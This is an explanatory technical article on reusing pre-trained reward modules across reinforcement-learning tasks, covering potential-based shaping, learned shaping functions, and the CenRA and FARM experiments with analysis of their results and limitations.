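# Reusing a Pre-trained Reward or Knowledge Module for New Tasks in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning: When Transfer Helps and When It Fails

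## What is reused, and how an added reward can help or mislead

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour, without being shown the correct action. Learning this way takes a lot of experience, and an agent that starts every new task knowing nothing has to gather that experience from scratch each time. One way researchers try to reduce this repetition is to store what was learned on earlier tasks in a separate module, often a model that scores behaviour, and use it to guide a new agent on a new task.

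The usual mathematical description of a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics (the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next) and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, each multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step counts for 0.9² = 0.81 at the start. The value of a state is the expected return from that state, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An optimal policy maximizes the expected return from every state.

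In multi-task reinforcement learning, one or more agents face several such processes, either together or one after another. The tasks can differ in any component. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. A second version of the task might change the available joint torques, the reward formula, the physics or the starting posture. The kind of change affects how well a reused module works. For example, a module that scores closeness to a destination will probably work better with weaker joints than with a new destination.

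### Three things to do with an old module

The source tasks are the tasks the module was trained on, and the target task is the new one. For the target task, the designer can freeze the module, keep training it, or not use it.

Frozen reuse keeps the module's parameters fixed while a new policy trains. This takes little compute, but any error the module makes about the new task persists throughout training. Even guidance that suits the task can become outdated as training continues. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Castagna, 2025) describes how, as a student agent improves, advice from a teacher agent that helped at first may override better actions the student has learned.

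Under joint updating, the pre-trained module keeps learning from target-task experience alongside the policy. This may correct the module's errors, but the policy has to learn from a reward that changes during training.

Training from scratch can mean training an agent with no module, or training an agent whose module has the same design as the pre-trained module but starts untrained. Only the comparison with an untrained module isolates what the source tasks contributed, because an agent with no module lacks both the knowledge from those tasks and the module's added structure.

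The term "zero-shot" causes a similar confusion. Zhu and colleagues use it for transfer that yields a zero-shot policy, meaning an agent that can be applied directly to the target task with no training interaction there. A zero-shot reward is weaker, because the reward model can score behaviour on the new task without further training, but a policy still has to learn from those scores, possibly over millions of steps. It saves the work of designing or learning a reward, and it may shorten exploration.

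### Measuring whether the module helped

*Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) lists the common measures of transfer and their weaknesses. Each measure compares learning on the target task with and without the transferred knowledge.

- Early advantage, or jumpstart, is the gain in performance at the very start. It ignores everything the agent learns afterwards.
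- Final performance is the level at which learning settles. It can be hard to tell when that has happened, and two agents may settle at the same level after very different amounts of experience.
- The area under the learning curve is the total reward over training. The result depends on when the experimenters stop: given enough time, a slow learner that ends slightly higher overtakes a quick one that ends slightly lower.
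- Steps to a threshold is the experience an agent needs to reach a set level of performance, and the answer can change with the level.

They also define a transfer ratio, the gain in area divided by the area without transfer. If transfer raises the area from 500 to 1,000, the ratio is 1.0. If both agents also receive an extra point at the end of each of 500 episodes, regardless of what they did, the areas become 1,000 without transfer and 1,500 with it. The ratio falls to 0.5, even though neither agent has learned anything different. Zhu and colleagues use the same name for the ratio of final performances, so the transfer ratios in two papers may be different quantities.

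Researchers must also decide whether to count the time spent on the source tasks as part of the new agent's training time. Taylor and Stone found that most of the methods they surveyed were evaluated without counting it. Leaving it out seems reasonable when the module will serve many later tasks or already exists for other reasons. It is harder to defend when there is only one target task, because training on that task directly might have taken less time overall.

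Negative transfer means that the agent learns the target task worse with the transferred module than without it. "Worse" is ambiguous in the ways described above. For example, a module can delay the first success but speed up all learning after it.

### Why a sparse reward invites help

The environment reward defines the task, and it is sparse when the agent receives it only on success. A sparse reward is easy to specify but gives an untrained agent almost no information to learn from. Suppose success takes twenty correct choices in a row, each between two options. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), and every failure returns zero, whether the agent went wrong at the first choice or the last.

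An auxiliary reward fills the gap. The agent trains on

r = r_env + λ r_aux,

where the module supplies r_aux and the weight λ sets how much it counts. If the module has picked up from earlier tasks which states tend to lie on the way to success, the agent receives usable feedback from its first steps instead of after its first success. The trouble is that the agent maximises the sum. Nothing in the learning algorithm separates the part that defines the task from the part its designers intended as a hint.

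A corridor is enough to show the consequence. Take γ = 0.9. The new goal lies three steps to the right of the start; arriving there pays 1 and ends the episode, so walking straight to it is worth 0.81. One step to the left lies the goal of an earlier task. A module trained on that task, now frozen, pays 0.2 for every step that enters the old goal or stays there. An agent that steps left and never leaves collects

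0.2λ(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.2λ / (1 − 0.9) = 2λ.

Once λ exceeds 0.405, collecting the bonus forever earns more than the 0.81 from going straight to the new goal, so the optimal policy for the combined reward abandons the new goal. An agent that collects the bonus k times and then walks the four steps to the new goal earns 2λ(1 − 0.9ᵏ) + 0.729 × 0.9ᵏ. This is a weighted average of 2λ and 0.729, so mixing the two plans cannot earn more than the better of them.

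At λ = 0.5, the bonus is 0.1 per step, a tenth of the reward for reaching the new goal, but the agent can collect it indefinitely, whereas it receives the goal reward only once. An agent trapped collecting the bonus scores 1.0 on the combined reward, above the 0.81 of an agent that does the task, even though its environment reward is zero. An experimenter who plots only the combined reward will therefore miss the problem. The measures of transfer are informative here only if the experimenter computes them on the environment reward.

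An added reward misled an agent that Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained in 1998 to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. Klassen (2016), in a presentation titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account that the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and was not punished on the rest.

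### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of bonus that makes such loops worthless. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. For a step from s to s', pay

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

They proved that, for any Φ, a policy is optimal with this bonus if and only if it is optimal without it.

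The reason is a cancellation. Take any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … and add up the discounted bonuses along it:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second. The Φ(s₂) terms from the second and third brackets cancel in the same way, and so on, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). This value depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

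The same argument works from any state after any first action, and gives

Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of every action in a state, so the ranking of the actions does not change. Klassen points out that this identity holds for every policy, not just the optimal one, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. When an episode ends after a few steps, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not fade, so the designer should set the potential of final states to zero. Otherwise the bonus can favour some endings over others.

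If the corridor instead uses a potential of 1 at the old goal and 0 everywhere else, entering the old goal gives a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Each further step there gives 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. Discounted from the second step onwards, these penalties add up to −0.9, so staying for ever is worth 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. An agent that leaves on the step after entering receives −1, which is discounted to −0.9 and also cancels the entry reward. Raising λ does not bring the trap back, because λΦ is also a potential.

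| Plan from the start | Frozen bonus, weight λ | Potential, weight λ |
|---|---|---|
| Walk right to the new goal | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Step left and stay for ever | 2λ | 0 |
| Step left once, then walk to the new goal | 0.656 + 0.2λ | 0.656 |

The theorem permits any potential, including useless ones. According to Klassen, a good choice approximates the optimal value of each state. If Φ equals that value, the best action in every state has a shaped value of zero and every inferior action has a negative value, so the agent can choose well by looking one step ahead. A rough estimate can also help. In one experiment, Ng and colleagues used a grid in which a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. They roughly estimated the moves needed to reach the goal as the number of grid steps divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. They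 reported that potentials based on distances and subgoals substantially reduced learning time.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that a learner that receives potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives no bonuses but starts with its Q-values set to the potential. The potential therefore acts as a set of initial estimates, and a bad potential slows learning. In the corridor, the agent starts with an estimate of 1 for the old goal, so once it has stepped there, it will tend to return until experience lowers the estimate. The theorem that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn quickly or find that policy before training ends.

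The guarantee still holds if a designer keeps updating the module's potential while the policy trains. Zhu and colleagues describe an extension to potentials that change over time, in which a step from s at time t to s' at time t' adds a reward of γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t). The sum still telescopes because the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the amount added when it entered.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any bonus outside the potential form may produce suboptimal policies. Such a bonus can fail under some dynamics but be harmless in a particular task, as the frozen module in the corridor is while λ stays below 0.405. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, later worked out the full set of reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies of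 a particular task. Still, a designer who reuses a module on a task nobody has analysed will rarely know where the safe range ends. Many learned modules lack the potential form, including the reward agent in CenRA, which Ma, Luo and colleagues (2024) present in *Centralized Reward Agent for Knowledge Sharing and Transfer in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*.

### Shaping functions learned on earlier tasks

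Designing a potential by hand for each task makes the method much less appealing. Konidaris and Barto (2006) proposed in *Autonomous Shaping* that the agent learn the potential from the tasks it has already solved.

Their approach uses two descriptions of each state. The "problem-space" description identifies the state within the current task, for example by its position on a building's map, and does not carry over to another building. The "agent-space" description consists of sensor readings that keep their meaning across tasks, such as the temperature reading of a robot looking for heat sources. After solving a task, the agent has an approximate value for each state it visited. It then trains a function L to predict these values from the sensor readings alone. On a new task, L provides the initial value estimate for each state the agent encounters, and ordinary reinforcement learning then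 corrects the estimates. By Wiewiora's equivalence, initializing values this way amounts to potential-based shaping with L as the learned potential.

The test was a simulated puzzle in which the agent steers a rod around obstacles until the tip touches a target. Each action gives a reward of −1, and reaching the target gives 1,000. Five beacons emit signals that fade with distance. In the first experiment, one beacon was always on the target and the other four were placed at random. The agents trained in small workspaces of 10 × 10 or 15 × 15 units and were then tested in one of 40 × 40 units, with L frozen.

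*Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features* (Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto, 2012) reports the results more fully. The shortest solution to the large task took 69 steps. Agents without a learned L needed over 100,000 steps to reach the target for the first time. After one practice task, agents needed just over 70,000 steps at most, and after six they needed between 20,000 and 40,000. When three beacons surrounded the target in a triangle, agents needed roughly 25,000 steps or fewer after a single practice task.

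Nearly all of the gain came early. On the large task, agents with a learned L took about as many episodes to converge as agents that started with uniformly high values, and slightly more than agents that started from zero. Konidaris and colleagues suggest that the trained agents had to unlearn some over-optimistic estimates. The benefit of transfer is therefore large when measured by steps to the first success but disappears when measured by episodes to convergence.

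They then kept the beacon on the target during practice but, in the large task, placed it at a blend of the target's position and a random position, with weight η on the random position. Transfer still helped while η was below 0.5. When η was 1, the beacon carried no information, and a trained agent could take nearly four times as long as an untrained one to find the target for the first time. Agents with more practice also did worse than agents with less. In an earlier technical report, *Autonomous Shaping*, Konidaris and Barto (2005) had conceded that an unfortunate set of training tasks might leave an agent worse off than no training, but they did not expect it to do "much worse" than an agent without shaping. The nearly fourfold slowdown seems to contradict that expectation, at least for the first episode.

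When the beacon kept any connection with the target (η below 1), the trained agents overtook the untrained ones within the first few episodes. This fits the theory, since L only sets the initial estimates and experience overwrites them. The same module can therefore show negative transfer in the first episode and positive transfer soon after, as it did at η = 0.7.

According to Konidaris and colleagues, this kind of transfer requires the tasks to share features, in the form of sensor readings that mean the same thing in each task. Reward must also follow at least approximately the same rule across tasks (for example, finding food always gives the same amount). The frozen module in the corridor fails the first requirement because it ties reward to a place that stopped mattering when the goal moved. A module that had learned to value the signal from a beacon at the goal would have drawn the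 agent to the right.

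## One reward agent for many tasks, frozen or updated: CenRA

Konidaris and Barto's agents used their learned potential only to set their first value estimates, which later experience could overwrite. The module in CenRA, the Centralized Reward Agent framework, has more influence because it gives the policy an extra reward at every step throughout training. Ma and colleagues first circulated the method in 2024 and published it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They tried the same trained module on unfamiliar tasks both frozen and with further training, which directly tests how much freezing the module hurts performance.

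### A learner whose action is a reward

CenRA grew out of ReLara, a single-task system introduced in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent* (Ma, Sima and colleagues, 2024). ReLara trains two agents side by side. The policy agent chooses the robot's actions. The reward agent takes the current state s and the action a that the policy agent has just chosen, and outputs an auxiliary reward ρ within fixed limits. The policy agent trains on r_env + λρ.

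For the reward agent, ρ is an action, just as a joint torque is an action for the policy. The reward agent's own reward is the environment reward alone, so outputting a large ρ does not in itself increase it. From the reward agent's perspective, the policy is part of the environment. The policy learns from ρ and moves the robot, which may or may not produce environment reward. The outcome depends partly on the policy's parameters, which the reward agent cannot observe, so it has to choose ρ from s and a.

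Each learner consists of an actor, a network that picks an action, and a critic, a network that predicts the return. The reward agent's critic, Q_R(s, a, ρ), predicts the discounted environment reward that will follow when the policy takes action a in state s and the reward agent suggests ρ. Its training target is

y = r_env + γQ′_R(s′, a′, ρ′),

where s′, a′ and ρ′ are the next state, action and suggestion, and Q′_R is a slowly updated copy of the critic that keeps the target from shifting too fast. The critic minimises the squared error (Q_R(s, a, ρ) − y)². With γ = 0.9, no environment reward on this step and an estimate of 0.5 for the next, the target is 0.45. The actor minimises −E[Q_R(s, a, ρ)], with ρ drawn from its own output, which pushes it towards suggestions that the critic rates highly. The policy's critic has a target of the same kind, except that the combined reward r_env +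 λρ takes the place of r_env.

The algorithm links a suggestion to its consequences more loosely than this description implies. ReLara stores the suggestion made at each step the robot takes, and the reward agent's critic learns from these stored suggestions. But the policy trains on new suggestions from the latest version of the reward agent, so the suggestions the critic evaluates are not the ones that changed the policy. The critic can learn which states and actions tend to precede success, but it has little evidence for telling a good ρ from a bad one in the same situation.

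Useful rewards still emerged. In MountainCar, where a car has to reach a flag, the suggested rewards were close to random for the first 50,000 steps. By step 100,000, they were higher for states near the flag than for other states. Ma and colleagues argue that even the early noise helps, because a policy explores more when it receives varied rewards than when it receives only zeros. A pre-trained reward agent skips this random phase on a new task, which saves time if its guidance is right. If it is wrong, the policy may do less of the random exploration that could have revealed the error.

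The ReLara experiments used ten simulated control tasks that gave a reward of 1 for meeting the goal and 0 otherwise. In RobotPush, where a robot arm pushes a cube to a target, ReLara's average return over training was 58.7, and none of the six comparison methods exceeded 0.55. ReLara had no advantage on some other tasks. PPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm, scored 110.4 to ReLara's 103.6 on RobotReach, where the arm only has to touch a point, and also did slightly better on MountainCar.

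Several ReLara results bear on reuse, including those for the weight λ, although every reward agent started untrained. On RobotPush, weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 gave returns of 0.3, 58.7, 5.6, 0.4 and 0.1. On AntStand, where a four-legged robot has to stand up, the best of the five weights was 0.5. Ma and colleagues describe the method as generally robust to the weight, and on several tasks it was, but on RobotPush it seems to work at only one of the five settings. Anyone who moves a reward agent to a new task may therefore need to choose λ again.

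A variant whose reward agent received only the state, not the action, scored 2.2 on RobotPush and 48.4 on RobotReach, less than half the full version's score on each task. Much of the reward agent's benefit in these tasks therefore came from evaluating actions. This might make it harder to reuse on a robot that responds differently to the same commands, since it would still score those commands by their old effects.

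In ReLara, switching the bonus off halfway through training lowered the average return from 67.8 to 40.9 on AntFar, where the four-legged robot has to crawl a set distance, and from 58.7 to 40.0 on RobotPush. Supplying the bonus only in the second half gave even lower returns, 26.5 on AntFar and 12.3 on RobotPush. These are averages over the whole of training, so they partly reflect how early each agent began to succeed. Without these losses, switching the bonus off midway would seem a sensible safeguard against a misleading module, because the policy would finish training on the environment reward alone.

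Ma and colleagues also concede that a reward agent may be redundant or even harmful when the environment reward is already informative. They give the example of a humanoid robot learning to stand up. If the task already rewards the height of the robot's centre of gravity, extra rewards could slow early learning.

### Four policies and one reward agent

CenRA uses a separate policy agent for each source task, but all of them share one reward agent. The policy agents never exchange parameters or actions. Each one trains on its own environment reward plus λ times a scalar "knowledge reward" from the reward agent, so one task can affect another only through the knowledge reward.

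The reward agent learns with the same kind of critic and actor objectives as in ReLara, but from a shared replay buffer that stores past steps from all the policies. CenRA uses two weights to decide how much to sample from each task. The similarity weight favours tasks that are unlike the others, which might be outweighed in a uniform sample, and the performance weight favours tasks on which the policy is lagging.

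Ma and colleagues tested the weights by removing them in three domains, each with four source tasks. In 2DMaze, the agent fetches a key and leaves through a door. In 3DPickup, it finds and picks up an object in a three-dimensional maze. In MujocoCar, it drives a simulated car to a marked area. The table shows the published scores averaged over the four tasks in each domain. It also includes ReLara, which trained a separate reward agent for every task.

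| Reward agent | 2DMaze | 3DPickup | MujocoCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, both weights (CenRA) | 0.91 | 0.78 | 515 |
| Shared, no similarity weight | 0.87 | 0.78 | 350 |
| Shared, no performance weight | 0.83 | 0.56 | 332 |
| Shared, neither weight | 0.72 | 0.53 | 267 |
| Separate for each task (ReLara) | 0.80 | 0.57 | 430 |

Without the weights, the shared reward agent did worse than separate ones in all three domains. Sharing experience between related tasks helped only when CenRA controlled the mixture. This is negative transfer among the source tasks, before any new task is introduced. It was clearest in MujocoCar, where one target area reached a return of 677 with neither weight, while the other three reached 58, 257 and 78. With both weights, all four returns were between 448 and 588. The area that had reached 677 fell to 448, which is consistent with a limitation Ma and colleagues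 acknowledge, that attention to lagging tasks may hold back the leading ones.

The performance weight seems to matter more than the similarity weight. Removing the similarity weight in 3DPickup left the average unchanged and made the four scores more even, so the evidence that outlying tasks need special treatment comes from the other two domains.

(The main results give CenRA 0.880 on the 3DPickup source tasks, whereas the four scores in the ablation average 0.780. One of the published figures is probably a misprint. CenRA is well ahead of ReLara's 0.565 with either.)

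The other two sets of source tasks come from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening drawers. Ma and colleagues replaced its usual detailed rewards with a sparse one. ML10-sparse has 10 source tasks and ML50-sparse has 45. CenRA averaged 0.875 on ML10-sparse and 0.755 on ML50-sparse, compared with 0.674 and 0.541 for ReLara. CenRA's advantage over other ways of sharing is less certain. PiCor, a multi-task method that shares no reward agent, scored 0.865 on ML10-sparse. The standard errors there were 0.230 for PiCor and 0.121 for CenRA, so the scores don't show which method is better. The gap was wider on ML50-sparse, where PiCor scored 0.672.

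### The same module on new tasks, frozen and updated

For the transfer test, Ma and colleagues kept the trained reward agent, discarded the policies and trained new ones on held-out tasks from the same domains, with five tasks for each Meta-World set and one for each of the other domains. In one condition, the reward agent stayed frozen, so it supplied rewards zero-shot while the new policy still had to be trained. In the other, the reward agent kept learning along with the new policy.

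The experiments compared both versions with ReLara, whose reward agent started untrained, and with a base learner that had no reward agent. For tasks with discrete actions, the base learner was DQN, which estimates the value of each available action. For tasks with continuous actions, it was soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus for varied behaviour. Each task used ten random seeds, and the scores are average returns over 100 test episodes.

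| Domain | Base learner | ReLara | CenRA, frozen | CenRA, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML10-sparse | 0.228 | 0.702 | 0.887 | 0.902 |
| ML50-sparse | 0.210 | 0.612 | 0.809 | 0.824 |
| 2DMaze | 0.263 | 0.759 | 0.894 | 0.952 |
| 3DPickup | 0.158 | 0.263 | 0.678 | 0.963 |
| MujocoCar | 129 | 225 | 525 | 532 |

The frozen reward agent beat both comparison methods in every domain, and the updated one beat the frozen one in every domain. Because MujocoCar returns are on a different scale, the cost of freezing is easier to compare as a share of the gain:

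share kept = (frozen − base) / (updated − base).

In 3DPickup, the frozen agent kept (0.678 − 0.158) / (0.963 − 0.158) = 0.520 / 0.805, or 65%, of the gain. It kept 92% in 2DMaze and about 98% in the two Meta-World sets and MujocoCar.

Comparing the updated agent with the base learner overstates the benefit of pre-training, though, because the base learner lacks the module as well as the source-task experience. ReLara lacks only the experience. It achieved 70% of the updated agent's gain over the base learner on ML10-sparse, 65% on ML50-sparse and 72% in 2DMaze, but only 13% in 3DPickup and 24% in MujocoCar. So pre-training accounted for most of the gain only in 3DPickup and MujocoCar.

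Using ReLara as the baseline also makes freezing look somewhat more costly.

| Domain | Updated agent's gain over ReLara | Share the frozen agent keeps |
|---|---|---|
| ML10-sparse | 0.200 | 93% |
| ML50-sparse | 0.212 | 93% |
| 2DMaze | 0.193 | 70% |
| 3DPickup | 0.700 | 59% |
| MujocoCar | 307 | 98% |

The shares for 2DMaze and 3DPickup are now fairly close, but freezing lowered the return by much more in 3DPickup (0.285) than in 2DMaze (0.058). In 3DPickup, the updated agent almost always succeeded, while the frozen one got about two thirds of the possible return.

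3DPickup may lose the most because its tasks differ in the object to fetch, which was a ball, a cube, a key or a health kit in the four source tasks. In 2DMaze the agent always needs a key and then a door, and only the layout changes. A reward agent that has learned to reward approaching the key can do so in another maze, but it may not have learned to reward approaching an object that was never a goal. MujocoCar's goal also changes from task to task, yet it lost almost nothing, so if this explanation is right, a new target area must appear in the car's observations in much the same way as the old ones. Each domain had only one held-out task, so the choice of task could explain the difference just as well.

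Ma and colleagues also mapped the reward agent's preferences in the new 2DMaze task by plotting the action that earned the highest knowledge reward at each position. Before the agent has the key, most of these actions lead towards it, and afterwards most lead towards the door and the exit. Some at the edges of the maze point the wrong way. The module therefore carried over something more general than a memorised route. However, the map doesn't show how large the rewards are, so it cannot rule out a loop in which the agent collects small bonuses without finishing.

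### How firm the numbers are

In Meta-World, the gap between the frozen and updated agents is 0.015 on both ML10-sparse and ML50-sparse, which is too small to interpret. The standard errors are 0.011 for the frozen agent and 0.021 for the updated one on ML10-sparse, and 0.009 and 0.012 on ML50-sparse. Freezing might not hurt performance on these tasks. In 2DMaze, the gap is 0.058, a little under twice its standard error, which is at most weak evidence of a difference.

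The 3DPickup gap looks far more secure, because the standard errors are only 0.003 and 0.002. Those errors are surprisingly small. If the reward in every test episode were either 0 or 1, a mean of 0.678 over 1,000 independent episodes (ten agents with 100 each) would have a standard error of about 0.015. Even with errors that large, a gap of 0.285 would be hard to attribute to chance. But the standard errors cover only the variation between runs on the one task tested, so they don't show what the results would have been for a second new object.

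The Meta-World sets have more held-out tasks, but the published scores average over five of them. If 1 is the highest possible score, the frozen agent's 0.809 on ML50-sparse could come from five tasks near 0.8, or from four perfect tasks and a fifth at 0.045 (5 × 0.809 − 4). The average therefore doesn't show whether the module is moderately useful on all the tasks or useful on most and ruinous on one.

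All of these scores measure final performance. Ma and colleagues also plot learning curves for the three smaller domains, over 200,000 steps in 2DMaze and 3DPickup and 100,000 in MujocoCar, and report that the updated agent converges rapidly. The comparison leaves out the training steps used on the source tasks. For a single new maze, solving four others first would probably take more steps than the transfer saves.

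The new-task experiment also has no condition that starts the new policy from an old policy's parameters, and it leaves out the other multi-task methods, such as PiCor, which appear only in the source-task comparison. The experiment shows that a pre-trained reward agent beats an untrained one in these domains. It does not test whether transferring the reward agent works better than transferring the policy.

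### Errors that further training can and cannot correct

The knowledge reward lacks potential-based shaping's guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. Potential-based shaping computes the bonus from the states before and after a step, so two actions that lead from the same state to the same next state get the same bonus. The reward agent scores the action directly, so it can give the two actions different bonuses. Its training also doesn't force the bonuses around a loop of states to cancel.

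Ma and colleagues argue that the suggestions of ReLara's reward agent should keep the policy consistent with the original task because the agent pursues only the environment reward. They also say that they have no formal proof that the two learners converge. The argument is somewhat persuasive while both are learning, because the reward agent's own return falls if its bonuses distract the policy. It doesn't apply to a frozen reward agent, which has no objective on the target task and keeps giving the bonuses it learned to give on the source tasks, regardless of how they affect the policy.

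Updating the reward agent restores the feedback only if there is some environment reward to learn from. In the corridor example, the bonus may be large enough to keep the policy at the old goal on the left even while the reward agent keeps learning. As long as the policy stays there, the environment gives no reward. The critic's targets shrink towards zero for every suggestion, so the actor gets no signal about how to improve. The critic can learn that steps to the right precede success only when the policy happens to reach the new goal. If the bonus makes this rarer than it would be under random exploration, an updated reward agent could take longer to recover than an untrained one would take to learn.

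So joint updating is best suited to a module that is roughly right. The 3DPickup result is consistent with this, since the new policy earned 0.678 with the frozen agent, which gave the updated version plenty of successes to learn from. The result is little evidence of how well updating would work if the frozen module led to a score near zero.

Ma and colleagues drew every new task from the same domain as its source tasks and chose none to conflict with them, so the experiment doesn't show how the reward agent handles a conflicting task. Such a task would be easy to build. In a 2DMaze where the door is already open, fetching the key wastes steps, but a reward agent trained on the four source mazes would presumably still reward it. If touching the key ended the episode in failure, that reward would encourage the policy to fail. Comparing a frozen reward agent with an updated one and with ReLara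 in these mazes would show how much harm a confident but mistaken module does and whether further training undoes it.

The design also requires states and actions to have the same shape in every task, because the reward agent is one network with a fixed set of inputs. A robot with an extra joint or another camera cannot use the module without some conversion, and Ma and colleagues suggest preprocessing the inputs as future work. This requirement excludes many of the targets on which transfer would be most doubtful, but not all of them, since two tasks can have identical inputs and opposite goals.

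No independent replication of the CenRA experiments appears to be public, but other researchers have since tried a frozen reward agent of this kind in wireless networks.

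## A frozen reward model with a small adapter: FARM in wireless networks

On a new task, Ma and colleagues either froze CenRA's reward agent completely or kept training all of it. In *FARM*, Feiran You, Ni and colleagues (2026) instead froze a trained reward model and added an adapter, a small set of new parameters trained on the new task. Haozhe Ma, CenRA's lead author, also co-wrote *FARM*, so it extends that line of research and is not an independent check on it.

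The setting is a mobile network in which a base station with its own computer (an edge server) helps nearby users run computing jobs. In every time slot, a controller sets each user's transmit power and decides how much of that user's job to send to the server. The tasks differ in how the radio signal fluctuates, how heavy the traffic is, which constraints apply and whether the goal is a high data rate, short delays, low energy use or a mix of these.

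The best action depends heavily on the goal. Under the formulas and default settings of You and colleagues, raising a user's power from 1 to 2 watts on a channel with a gain of 1 lifts the data rate from 15.8 to 23.2 megabits per second, but it also raises the energy needed to send one megabit from 0.063 to 0.086 joules. A reward model that has learned to favour high power on data-rate tasks would therefore mislead a policy on an energy task, unless the model can tell the tasks apart.

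These tasks also give a reward in every slot (the objective minus a penalty for broken constraints), whereas CenRA's tasks gave one only on success. A reward agent may therefore help less here, as Ma and colleagues conceded.

### From past behaviour to a bonus

FARM trains its reward model in much the same way as CenRA trains its reward agent, but the model's input covers the last 32 slots rather than only the current state and action. For each slot, the model receives the observation, the action and the previous reward. A sequence network compresses this window into a list of features ψ.

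The model also receives a fixed vector c that describes the task: its channel, objective weights, service requirements and constraints. Two small functions of c rescale and shift the features,

ψ′ = a(c) ⊙ ψ + b(c),

where ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. This technique, FiLM, lets the same history produce different features in different tasks. The features then go to one of several "experts", separate output networks for different groups of objectives, and the chosen expert outputs the bonus r̂ within fixed limits. The policy trains on

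r_env + λ(c) · Norm(r̂),

where Norm keeps the bonus on a steady scale.

Another small network uses the task description to set the weight λ between 0.05 and 1. Because λ cannot be zero, FARM cannot switch off a harmful bonus. On a new task, the description doesn't change and this network stays frozen, so λ stays the same even if the policy is getting worse. It is also unclear how training tunes λ, since it appears in neither of the two losses the paper gives for the reward model.

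FARM first trains the reward model on ten source tasks, each with its own policy. For a target task, it freezes the model, compares the task's description with each source description by cosine similarity, and activates the expert used for the most similar source task. It then trains the adapter and a new policy together on the target task.

This routing could pick the wrong expert because the rule doesn't give the objective priority over the channel and traffic. Suppose four numbers describe a task: the weight on data rate, the weight on delay, the harshness of the channel and the traffic. The new task is (1, 0, 1, 1). A source task with the same objective, (1, 0, 0, 0), has a similarity of 1/√3, or 0.58. A source task with the opposite objective but the same channel and traffic, (0, 1, 1, 1), has a similarity of 2/3, or 0.67, so FARM would activate the delay expert for a data-rate task.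 The real descriptions are longer, and the paper reports no such mismatch.

The adapter is the least documented part. The paper does not specify its size, its place in the network or the loss used to train it.

### Source tasks: sharing a reward hurt on energy

On the source tasks, You and colleagues compared FARM with a single policy shared by all ten tasks and with CRA, their shared reward agent modelled on CenRA's. The baseline was soft actor-critic trained separately on each task. They summarise results for three groups of difficult tasks: those with an energy objective, those with Nakagami fading (a model of signal fluctuation with adjustable severity) and those with harsh or fast fading. The table gives each method's late-training score minus the baseline's.

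| Method | Energy | Nakagami | Harsh or fast fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared policy | −0.737 | −0.608 | −0.537 |
| Shared reward agent (CRA) | −0.331 | +0.831 | +0.512 |
| FARM | +0.041 | +1.207 | +0.812 |

The shared policy did worse than separate training in every group. The shared reward agent helped in two groups but lost 0.331 on Energy tasks, which is negative transfer among the source tasks. A possible reason, as in the power example, is that CRA has no task description and may reward the same transmission in an energy task as in a data-rate task. FARM, which has the description and separate experts, roughly matched separate training on Energy tasks. This fits the explanation, but no experiment removes the description or the experts to confirm it.

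The sizes of the gaps are harder to interpret because the objectives have different numerical scales. Two of the groups are defined by channel, and if those groups mix objectives, a task with large values could dominate the average.

### New tasks: the gain did not simply fall with distance

For the transfer test, every new policy had 40,000 steps, or 200 episodes. The score is the average over the last 15% of evaluations, and the gain is

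100 × (U_method − U_scratch) / |U_scratch|,

where U_scratch is the score of soft actor-critic trained from scratch. CRA's reward agent stayed entirely frozen. A further version of FARM replaced its sequence network, Mamba, with a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models.

| Target tasks | CRA, frozen | FARM | FARM with Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in source training (two tasks) | 1.2% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
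| Moderately shifted (one task) | 35.6% | 46.2% | 42.2% |
| Hard and unseen (two tasks) | 6.4% | 21.6% | 18.1% |

The frozen CRA agent has a positive average in every row, so a fixed reward model can help even when the environment already gives a reward at every step. It achieved 77% of FARM's gain on the moderately shifted task, but only 30% on the hard tasks and 12% on the seen ones. The two versions of FARM perform similarly throughout, so the choice of sequence network probably matters less than what they share.

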